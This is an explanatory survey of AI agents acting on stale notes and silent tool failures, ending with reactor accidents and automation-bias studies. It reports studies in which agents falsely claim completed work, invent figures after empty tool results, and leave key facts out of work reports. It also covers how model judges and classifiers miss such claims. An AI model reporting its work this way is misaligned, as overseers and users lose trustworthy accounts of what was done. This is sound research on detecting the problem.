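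Finding the outdated notes was only part of the benefit. The researchers told one agent exactly which notes were out of date, and it stopped using them but didn't look up the new facts. It succeeded only 53.8% of the time overall, barely better than with no checks, because it still didn't know what had replaced the outdated information.

ERRAND's advantage depends on good estimates of uncertainty. When the researchers replaced them with uncalibrated ones, success fell by 13 points to 58.3%, no better than the simpler methods. A retailer that guesses how quickly its data changes may lose the advantage in the same way. The results also come from the developers' own simulations with small models. The agent in them received ready-made notes, whereas most agents write at least some of their own.

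### When a timestamp helps

The simplest remedy would be to put a date on every note. Nakayashiki tried this by showing the date of the latest record on each note's subject beside the note. The agents were no more likely to open the source of the withdrawn ban. The rate fell by 4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 11 to a rise of 3. But three of the six notes had newer records, so the dates didn't single out the ban, and the agents may have noticed the dates and checked a different note.

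Dates are much more useful when an agent has to choose between two versions of the same fact. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) gave models old and new statements about 468 real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and asked for the current answer. When the store held every version of each fact, one model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without dates and 98.3% when each statement showed its year.

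The software also has to show the model which facts are out of date. In Murshed's tests, Graphiti, a memory system already in use, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use those marks. The same Qwen model answered 59.3% of questions correctly from the default search results and 89.3% when Murshed put the valid facts first.

The retailer's agent has only one note about orders_test, so it can't compare versions. The note is dated March, but some facts from March are still true. Age alone was a poor guide in Wu and colleagues' simulation, where a version of ERRAND that ranked notes only by age lost 6.6 points. Likewise, the harness records exactly how many seconds old a screenshot is, but not whether an advert has since covered the button.

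A date can still trigger a check if the harness or the agent acts on it. The retailer's harness could require the agent to reread the query log before deleting a database based on a note more than five days old. The agent would then find that the returns service has been using orders_test since June.

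## False reports of success from tools and from agents

Rereading the query log helps only if the search covers the database the agent means to check. Suppose the retailer's agent searches the log for "orders_test", but the log service files queries under internal identifiers such as db-4471. The search returns an empty list, marked as a success. The agent tells the engineer that nobody has used the database since March, and the engineer approves the deletion. Nothing raised an error, so the engineer has no reason to ask what the agent searched for.

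### A success code with the wrong answer

Most online services communicate over HTTP, in which every response carries a status code. Code 200 means the server handled the request, while codes of 400 and above indicate errors. Some services return 200 even when the work failed and put the error in the body of the response. A backup service might return 200 with the text "skipped: storage full". A harness that checks only the status code will treat this as a success, so the agent has to spot the error in the text.

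An answer that ignores part of the request is harder to spot because it contains no message about the omission. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer.

| Seniority filter | Company-size filter | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
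| vp | none | 160,884 |

All four requests returned code 200. The service's term for a vice-president is "vp", so "vice_president" matched nobody, and the result looks as if companies of that size had no vice-presidents. In the third request, the size range has a hyphen where the service requires a comma, so the service ignored the filter and returned the same number of records as it did without one. The hyphen is probably the more dangerous mistake, since an empty list may at least prompt an agent to check.

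Whether a service catches such mistakes depends largely on where its developer wrote the rules. Software can automatically reject a value that isn't permitted if the input schema lists the permitted ones, but if the list appears only in prose, the caller has to apply it. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public interface descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

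To detect ignored filters on live services, the researchers compared three versions of the same request: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value that a model might write. If the wrong value produced the same result as no filter, the service had ignored it. They scored 219 wrong values on services from 27 vendors. Excluding values that the service interpreted correctly anyway, none of the 111 values that broke a rule in the schema failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 (72%) that broke a rule stated only in prose.

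The zero is weak evidence about the vendors. The researchers reached every service through Monid, an intermediary run by an organisation they are affiliated with, and Monid's own software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The result shows that automatic checks work when the schema contains rules they can enforce. The 72% describes the vendors' behaviour, but only for cheap, read-only services that Monid offers.

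Information can also get lost between a service and the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. A small program called a wrapper turns each database's programming interface into a tool. They counted a call as a silent failure when it appeared to succeed but returned a result that was insufficient for the task, and nothing warned the agent or the user.

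Researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases, of which 52 arose in the programming interface and 25 in the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data. For example, ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which laboratory submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this mark, so the agent can't tell which submissions count.

The test cases targeted likely faults that a language model had found in the documentation, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of ordinary calls go wrong. Some of the cases also concern functions that an interface lacks, and an agent is less likely to mistake a missing function for a successful result. The audit is better evidence of where information disappears. The agent misread what it received in only five cases.

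An agent can make a gap in the data worse by describing a partial result as complete, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. If a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records", the user can't tell that any are missing. The agent in the audit generally told users about explicit errors, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a result might be cut short.

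### Whether agents notice wrong results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0% of the time with web search. Wrong results often replaced answers the models had got right without any tool.

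Following a search result is often sensible, because search results are usually right and may be newer than the model's training data. Some of the cases where models adopted a false result may therefore have been reasonable. But the models' written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or even contained the correct answer, so the problem wasn't always a failure to notice the error.

Agents also have trouble recovering from a bad first step. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong value that the schema allowed. Of 516 tasks that the agent had completed correctly in an unaltered run, 286 (55%) went wrong after the change. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

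Li and colleagues tested how twelve models dealt with silent failures on live services. One field filtered people by department, and its description gave only one example, "executive", though the service accepted at least 17 terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

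The models then continued to a final answer. In 94 runs, the last response from the service was an empty list. The model had tried another value in only 11 of these runs, and none of those attempts found the missing records. One model looking for information security staff tried "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the service's term was "it". Another removed the filter, received 42.6 million records, and went back to guessing.

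In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no matching people existed, though it expressed some caution in about a third of these cases. In 12%, it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers", without indicating that the number hadn't come from the service. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a testbed with deliberately broken files, databases and web servers, where agents sometimes reported specific results they had never obtained.

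The 88 failures all come from one poorly documented field. On services from two other vendors, the models never received an empty list in this way, partly because they could guess standard values such as "en" for English. They made a less obvious mistake on a car-sales service whose description listed the possible conditions as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, they searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepted "cpo". The search returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind.

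### False success in customer service

Besides tool errors, false reports can come from agents that claim to have completed work that they never did or did wrongly. Advani (2026) measured this in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* using tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers. After each run, software compares the state of the system with the state the task required, regardless of what the agent said.

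Advani collected 9,876 public runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's closing message. A message such as "your refund has been processed" counted as a false success. A failure counted as honest if the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, passed the customer to a person, or was still asking for permission.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
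|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in about a tenth of all runs. If they also claimed success in every run that succeeded, roughly 12% of their success claims were false.

The sorting relied on phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", so it may have mislabelled some accurate statements about one part of a task as false successes. A person who read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes agreed with 92 of the labels. The share of failures with this label ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model produced long reasoning before its false claims, but the reasoning consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, not checks of whether it had.

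In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the customer can also act on the system and check its state. If the agent says the phone's connection works, the simulated customer can test it and object. This may well explain the low rate, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only such domain, it had only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in more than one way.

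Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) note in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that 20 of the telecom tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a person. Advani's method counts a closing message about a transfer as an honest failure, so part of the contrast may come from the tasks themselves.

Advani found a higher rate of false success, 75.8%, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so this figure doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' wording. But the models were much older, among them GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success, and left out 1,042 runs of the other two in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Counting those 1,042 runs as failures would lower the rate to about 49%.

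The agents in these two designs recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records (71%) were false. This percentage is the more useful figure for somebody who relies on the recorded status.

### Why model judges missed false successes

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges and measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every run a score for how likely it is to be a failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

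$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F = s_T)$$

Here $s_F$ is the score of the false success and $s_T$ is the score of the true one. Guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge gets 1.

The highest judge score on tau2-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, which suggests that the agent's confident wording misled it. Giving the model the full task description, including the expected actions, didn't help. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

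Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones go with false success. On tasks outside the training data, they scored about 0.83. If people review the 10% of runs that the classifier ranks as most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's alarms are false, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to review and prefers direct checks of the system state when the stakes are high.

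The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges saw no examples. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the other way round, the best average score was 0.70.

The labels also depend on some of the phrases that the classifiers use. Advani hid the 30 most informative phrases from one classifier, and its score hardly changed. But in that test the training data included other runs of the same tasks, so the classifier could still have learned which tasks usually go wrong.

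On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but these scores mean less than they seem to. Advani compared false successes only with failures that the agents had admitted. Every run had therefore failed, and a judge asked whether the agent had completed its task should have answered "no" each time. The agents' own status records also separate the two groups perfectly, so a classifier adds little.

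### Work reports from coding agents

A coding agent's final report may cover hours of work and be only partly true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and agents. They began with cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Smaller groups of claims misstated a count or test result, gave a faulty technical explanation, or credited work to the wrong file or version.

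In one case, an agent merged some changes, saw 225 tests pass, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the developer's request was about a contributor's copy. In another, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the previous version. In both cases, as with the databases in Frankfurt and Dublin, the evidence was accurate but concerned the wrong target.

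Correcting such a report took a median of three further messages from the developer and about six minutes of recorded work by the agent. These are only the errors that a developer noticed and the agent admitted, so unnoticed ones may be of different kinds. Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 other reports to estimate how common false or unsupported claims are, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, and company projects may differ.

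A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. The agents that had done the work answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A separate model answered 92.7% correctly when it read the full record of the work, but 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports.

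Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug, the reports supported 57% of the answers at the end, compared with 92% for the full record. In one task on Django, a web framework, the agent had worked out that its change could cause a server error for some users when they next visited from another device after a password change. The agent's reports didn't describe this condition.

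Some omissions are harmless, and a report that listed every command would be unreadable. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that agents' reports in 5,851 coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven, and that this share was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction. To exclude harmless omissions, Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor. The gap between reports and full records was still about 36 percentage points on questions that both models considered relevant.

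The largest group of lost facts were ones the reports mentioned without enough detail. In one report, the agent mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't identify its two test scripts or explain what each one checked. Adding a bare mention of missing facts to the reports did not improve the reading model's answers. Accuracy rose by about eight points when the researchers had a model rewrite the reports at the same length using the full record.

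### Checking a report against the record

Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

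These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, partly because the model is newer. The task is also easier in one respect. FaithDetector looks for claims that the record contradicts or doesn't support, and the human annotators used the same record, whereas Advani's judges had to work out whether a simulated database had reached the right state. Agreement between judges also depended on the task in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, where two model judges often disagreed when they classified an agent's behaviour but mostly agreed when they compared its answer with a known correct one.

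Comparing a report with the record doesn't help when the record itself is wrong. If the retailer's agent writes that its log search found no queries, the record supports the claim. FaithDetector could flag the broader claim that nobody uses the database, but it couldn't find the queries filed under db-4471.

### Progress reports during a task

Many agent frameworks end a run based on the model's own signals. Wang and colleagues describe a tau2-bench run in which the agent had to restore a mobile connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The last measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the agent declared the task done and the harness ended the run.

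To test such signals, the researchers asked models to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, then compared the tags with the actual state. Four of the eleven models they ran on all the telecom tasks rarely supplied the tag. Among the others, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong tags in the middle of a task named an earlier stage, and a minority marked the task as complete.

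GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake, often reporting that work remained after it had finished. Once the researchers allowed for a formatting error, its reports were correct every time in the middle of a task, but only 48% of the time after it had finished. This error is usually safer, though it could lead a harness to repeat an action that has already succeeded.

A claim of completion can also be ambiguous. In a set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the last step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, averaged over nine models. The whole task was unfinished, but some of these claims may have referred only to the agent's own part. A harness that stops on the word "completed" can't distinguish between the two meanings.

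Wang and colleagues had agents work through complete tasks under two harnesses. One relied on completion markers, and the other stopped when the agent made no further tool call. Agents finished 13 percentage points fewer tasks under the first harness, where missing markers ended 22.7% of runs and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Those agents also had extra instructions about reporting, which may account for some of the difference in tasks finished.

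### When one report becomes the next signal

A false report does more damage when someone else acts on it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent working on a travel booking clicked on a page but never took the snapshot that would have shown the result. It still wrote that it could see the reservation details, then created two real calendar events with flight times and the status "confirmed". A person or another agent who opens that calendar would see two ordinary entries, with no sign that the agent hadn't checked the booking.

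Agents also leave records for each other. In one of the conversations that Yang, He and colleagues studied, a project had six open to-do items and the agent added four, but it reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. The wrong total was also in the project's status file, where a later session could have read it. The developer asked about the jump, and the agent recounted and corrected the file.

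A supervisor also depends on reports. Xu and colleagues had a model act as supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. The instruction changed 19 percentage points more often when they added a fact the reports had failed to convey than when they added one the supervisor could already have known. The evidence that the supervisor used the specific fact was weaker, and a human supervisor might react differently. How often a false report misleads the next agent in real projects is still unknown. Yang, He and colleagues suggest following reports through later work to find out.

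They also suggest that agents state what each check covered and what remains unverified. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the developer that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent should have reported that the isolated test passed and that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

The retailer's agent could likewise write: "A log search for 'orders_test' returned no rows. I have not confirmed that the log uses this name." An engineer who knows the log uses internal identifiers would catch the mistake before approving the deletion. If the agent writes only "no longer in use", the next agent inherits another note like the one from March, but with a recent date.

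## How human operators rely on indicators and automated aids

Like AI agents, people who run power stations and fly aircraft act on reports about equipment they cannot see. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost minute by minute, and psychologists have used simulators to test how people respond to bad advice from a computer. Both help to distinguish faults in an instrument from faults in how people use it.

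### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. Seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power that held the valve open, which also turned off a lamp on the control panel, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But it had stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

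According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the lamp showed only that the control system had sent its signal to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open during start-up tests, so the danger was known, but the lamp could not detect a stuck valve.

Other readings did respond to the open valve. The pipe that carried the escaping steam was hot, but the operators knew that the valve had been leaking before the accident and that it had just opened normally, which would leave the pipe hot for a while. A hot pipe was therefore likely whether or not the valve had closed, so by the belief-updating formula given earlier, it should have shifted the operators' opinion only a little.

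The plant's rules required operators to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line, if the pipe's temperature exceeded 130°F (54°C). The President's Commission found that the block valve was still open at the time of the accident, although temperatures had been well above that limit. If operators had closed it, a stuck relief valve would have released nothing. Tolerating the leak removed this protection and also made the pipe's temperature, the best remaining evidence of a stuck valve, ambiguous.

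The water level in the pressuriser also misled the operators. This tank normally holds a cushion of steam above the water, which regulates the pressure. The relief valve sat on top of the tank, and as steam escaped through it, water from the rest of the system moved up into the tank. The gauge correctly showed the level rising while the plant was losing coolant. The operators used this level to judge how much water was in the whole system, and their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

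Falling pressure didn't fit the idea that the system was too full, but the operators' training and written procedures didn't cover pressure falling while the water level rose, and the training simulator couldn't reproduce it. At 4:11 an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, where temperature and pressure also rose. A leak inside the relief valve's line explained all of these readings, but the operators explained each one separately.

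Someone who arrived for the shift change at about 6 a.m. noticed the temperature of the discharge pipe and closed the block valve. The newcomer had the same instruments but hadn't spent two hours believing the relief valve was closed.

### Operator error and the control room

Some investigations concluded that operator error was the basic cause, because the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed that leaving the cooling on would have kept the accident minor, but wrote that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It pointed to training, procedures and the control room.

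The control room made important signals hard to pick out. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit. Many instruments were out of calibration. A maintenance tag hung over the lamp for one of the valves that controlled emergency water to the steam generators. During the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but did not notice that closed valves were blocking their flow. The gauge for the discharge pipe was on the back of a seven-foot-high panel.

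The Commission also found no systematic check of valves and plant status when shifts changed, a job that checklists now often do.

### What regulators required afterwards

Engineers distinguish direct from indirect indication. A direct indication of a valve's position comes from a sensor that responds to the valve itself, while an indirect one comes from something connected with the valve, and that connection can fail. The lamp and the pipe temperature at Three Mile Island were both indirect indications. A stuck valve could not affect the lamp. It did heat the pipe, but other things could too.

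The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, addressed the lamp in its programme of changes after the accident. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* describes an item that called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. A plant could comply by reliably measuring either the valve's position, with a sensor on the valve, or the flow in the discharge pipe. Flow is an indirect measure of position, but steam flows only if the valve is open, so a signal from the control system cannot produce the same reading by itself.

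The NRC also required control rooms to have a continuous reading of the water level in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. For reactors of the Three Mile Island type, it specified one instrument with a narrow range and another with a wide range. These readings would show a leak even if nobody knew which valve or pipe the water came from.

The action plan also recommended a study of displays that show which safety systems are out of service. According to NRC's *Task I.D*, such a display could help eliminate errors caused by valves in the wrong position, such as the closed valves behind the emergency pumps.

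### Dark lamps at Fukushima

The first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi had a cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back down by gravity. The system needs no pump, but it works only while the valves in the loop are open. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011 it started automatically, and operators then switched it off and on to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, nobody on the shift had operated it before that day.

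The tsunami then knocked out the electricity supply, including the batteries that powered the control panel. The lamps for the condenser's valves went dark, so the operators could not tell whether the valves were open. The designers had made the valves close if the circuit that detects broken pipes lost power, because nobody could then rule out a leak. The power failure therefore shut down most or all of the cooling and also turned off the lamps that would have shown the valves closing.

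Staff at the site's emergency centre assumed that the condenser was still running. Workers who went to read the gauge on its tank turned back when their instruments showed high radiation. Shortly after 6 p.m., some of the lamps came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam above the building, a sign that the condenser was working, but the steam soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed a valve again. Staff at the emergency centre still did not realise that the condenser was off. Inspectors later found that the tank still held plenty of water.

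A water-level reading then supported the mistaken belief. Soon after 9 p.m., with makeshift power, a gauge showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analyses indicate that the fuel had been uncovered for hours. The gauge worked by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a column of water in a separate pipe, whose height it assumed to be fixed. When heat boiled away part of that column, the gauge read too high by the amount lost:

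$$h_{\text{shown}} = h + d$$

Here $h$ is the true level and $d$ is the height missing from the column. If the column had lost two metres, a level 1.8 metres below the top of the fuel would appear to be 20 centimetres above it. The error came from overheating, which the operators were trying to detect.

Radiation in the reactor building and a very high containment pressure reading shortly before midnight finally showed that the cooling had failed. In May, workers recalibrated the water-level gauge and found that the water was more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

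In both accidents people had to interpret an unlit lamp. At Three Mile Island the lamp was off because the system had sent the valve a command to close, and at Fukushima because the panel had no power. If a panel had separate lamps for "open" and "closed", each lit by a sensor on the valve, two dark lamps would show that the reading was missing. Fukushima had separate lamps, and its operators realised that they no longer knew the valves' position, but their uncertainty did not reach the emergency centre.

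### Errors of omission and commission

A lamp or gauge gives a reading, whereas an automated aid recommends what to do. Following such an aid without checking is called automation bias, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not signal it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

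Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the main results, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

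The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The eight sessions, of about eight minutes each, included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction for six and gave a false one for the other six.

| What the aid did | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
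| Stayed silent (6 events) | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a false instruction (6 events) | 35% | not applicable |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

For the six silent events, any button press counted as noticing, so the 97% was scored more leniently than the 82%. The same standard applied to both groups, though, and students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also obeyed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

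The aid still improved the total score because it was usually right. It added about 13 percentage points on each event it handled well and subtracted about 51 on each event it got wrong, if the unaided students get credit for the false instructions they never received. At those rates, the students would do better without the aid if it failed on more than about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. This estimate assumes that people would rely just as heavily on a worse aid and that every mistake is equally serious, but in a cockpit, missing one fire matters far more than being late with several radio calls.

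Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire before the flight. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

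People may make such errors because they want to save effort, leave responsibility to the machine, or doubt themselves when it disagrees with them. In the student experiment, those who reported that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to obey more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so the errors may have influenced their answers.

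Later experiments suggest that people can make an error of commission because they skip the check, see contradictory information but discount it, or look at the information without taking it in. A reminder to look can help with the first problem but probably does much less for the other two.

### Experts, training and teams

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in the simulator.

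A second experiment in Skitka's report supports most of this but leaves open the possibility that training helps. She had 144 students work alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they had to, and taught a third group about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

None of these measures changed the number of omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Errors of commission weren't reduced by the word "Verify", the order to verify or the presence of a partner, who also had arithmetic to do, but they were reduced by learning about the errors. Students in that group obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. They still followed 43% of them, so it is accurate to say that the training "cannot prevent"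 these errors, although it did reduce them.

Wrong advice from AI aids can also mislead people. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists false suggestions about mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and accuracy fell at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the false advice. Experience doesn't always protect people, though, and one study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

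An agent can have the same mixed effect as the aid in Skitka's first experiment. In Tang and colleagues' 2025 study, people who reviewed Operator's work did better overall than people working alone, but some made an error of commission by approving a registration that the user didn't need.

### Whether reliance is a mistake

An operator who double-checks every reading has little time for other work. Relying on an indicator that is right 99 times in 100 is usually sensible, but people who do so will sometimes be wrong. Errors in an experiment or an accident report therefore don't by themselves show that anyone was careless.

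Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who objected that the word "complacency" blames operators for missing signals when the real fault may lie in the system's design. They also argued that operators are complacent only if they check less often than they should. Even an operator who checks at exactly the right rate will miss some faults.

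A simple model shows what such a standard could be. Suppose a machine fails without warning at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, each hour of undetected failure costs $c$, and each look costs $k$. An operator who looks every $T$ hours will discover a failure after $T/2$ hours on average, so the cost per hour is roughly

$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{\lambda c T}{2}$$

This is lowest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda c}}$$

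Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours on average, an undetected failure costs €200 an hour, and each check costs €1. To minimize the total expected cost, the operator should check once an hour. If failures are four times rarer, the operator should check every two hours. A failure will then go unnoticed for an hour on average, and an inspector who arrives afterwards may call the operator complacent even though the operator followed the best possible schedule.

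The same reasoning makes the students' 41% look less dramatic. Each gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone. A student who glanced at a gauge every 17 seconds would miss about 41% of such events, while one who glanced every ten seconds would miss none. The calculation is rough, and a third of the silent events concerned the map instead of the gauges. Still, the students could have missed that many events by looking somewhat less often, without anybody having stopped looking.

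The pilots are harder to defend in this way because they did not meet the standard they had stated themselves, whatever the ideal rate of checking is. The gap between what they considered safe and what they did may have arisen because they had time to reflect on a questionnaire but not during a fire warning. Even so, the gap is a good reason to change the display or the training.

The students' errors of commission are also hard to explain as efficient reliance. They knew that the gauges were always right, and the gauges were on the same screen as the aid. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that 18% of its instructions were wrong when 6% were. If skipping the gauges had freed their attention for the joystick, the students with the aid should have tracked the target better, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, a wrong button press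 had no consequences for them, so they had little reason to check as a pilot would.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulator and used it as a standard for judging data from earlier experiments. People with highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently at first but improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea that reliable automation gradually makes people complacent. In this model, unlike the formula above, the best pattern of looking does not depend on the automation's reliability, so whether an investigator judges someone complacent depends partly on the model used.

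Experiments can show whether an aid changes what people notice by comparing people who have it with people who face the same events without it. If researchers also record which readings people look at, they can tell whether someone skipped a check or saw the evidence and dismissed it. Researchers cannot determine how often people should look without weighing the effort of each look against the harm from each missed fault.

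Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper the Aerossurance article discusses, suggests dropping the label "complacency" and asking instead whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, why they accepted it. After a near miss on a British railway in 2015, a team of track workers agreed they had been complacent. They had walked back along the line before lunch with trains running, nothing had happened, and they assumed it would be safe to do it again afterwards. That account is more useful than the label because it identifies the signal they relied on.

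### Design lessons for displays

An indicator should show a measurement of the state. If it can show only a command, its label should make that clear. At Three Mile Island, a label reading "Close signal sent" would have given the operators a reason to look for other evidence. The retailer's database service could return "Deletion requested" instead of "deleted". A message such as "Not in the catalogue at 14:02" would be better still, because it reports an observation and its time.

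A display should also make it obvious when a reading is missing or old. The retailer's status line could read "Backups: on" long after the backup service had stopped, whereas "Last restorable copy: 3 August" would make the problem more obvious each week. A log search for a database that the log doesn't cover should return "no such database" instead of an empty list. People who pass on a reading should also say if it is missing or old. At Fukushima, staff at the emergency centre needed to hear that nobody knew whether the condenser was running.

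Important conclusions need a second reading that fails for a different reason than the first. The water-level gauge at Fukushima could not confirm whether the condenser was working, because the loss of cooling heated the gauge and made it read too high. Containment pressure was better evidence, since escaping steam raised it. To confirm a deletion, the retailer might compare the catalogue with the cloud provider's measurement of storage, which a faulty catalogue would not change.

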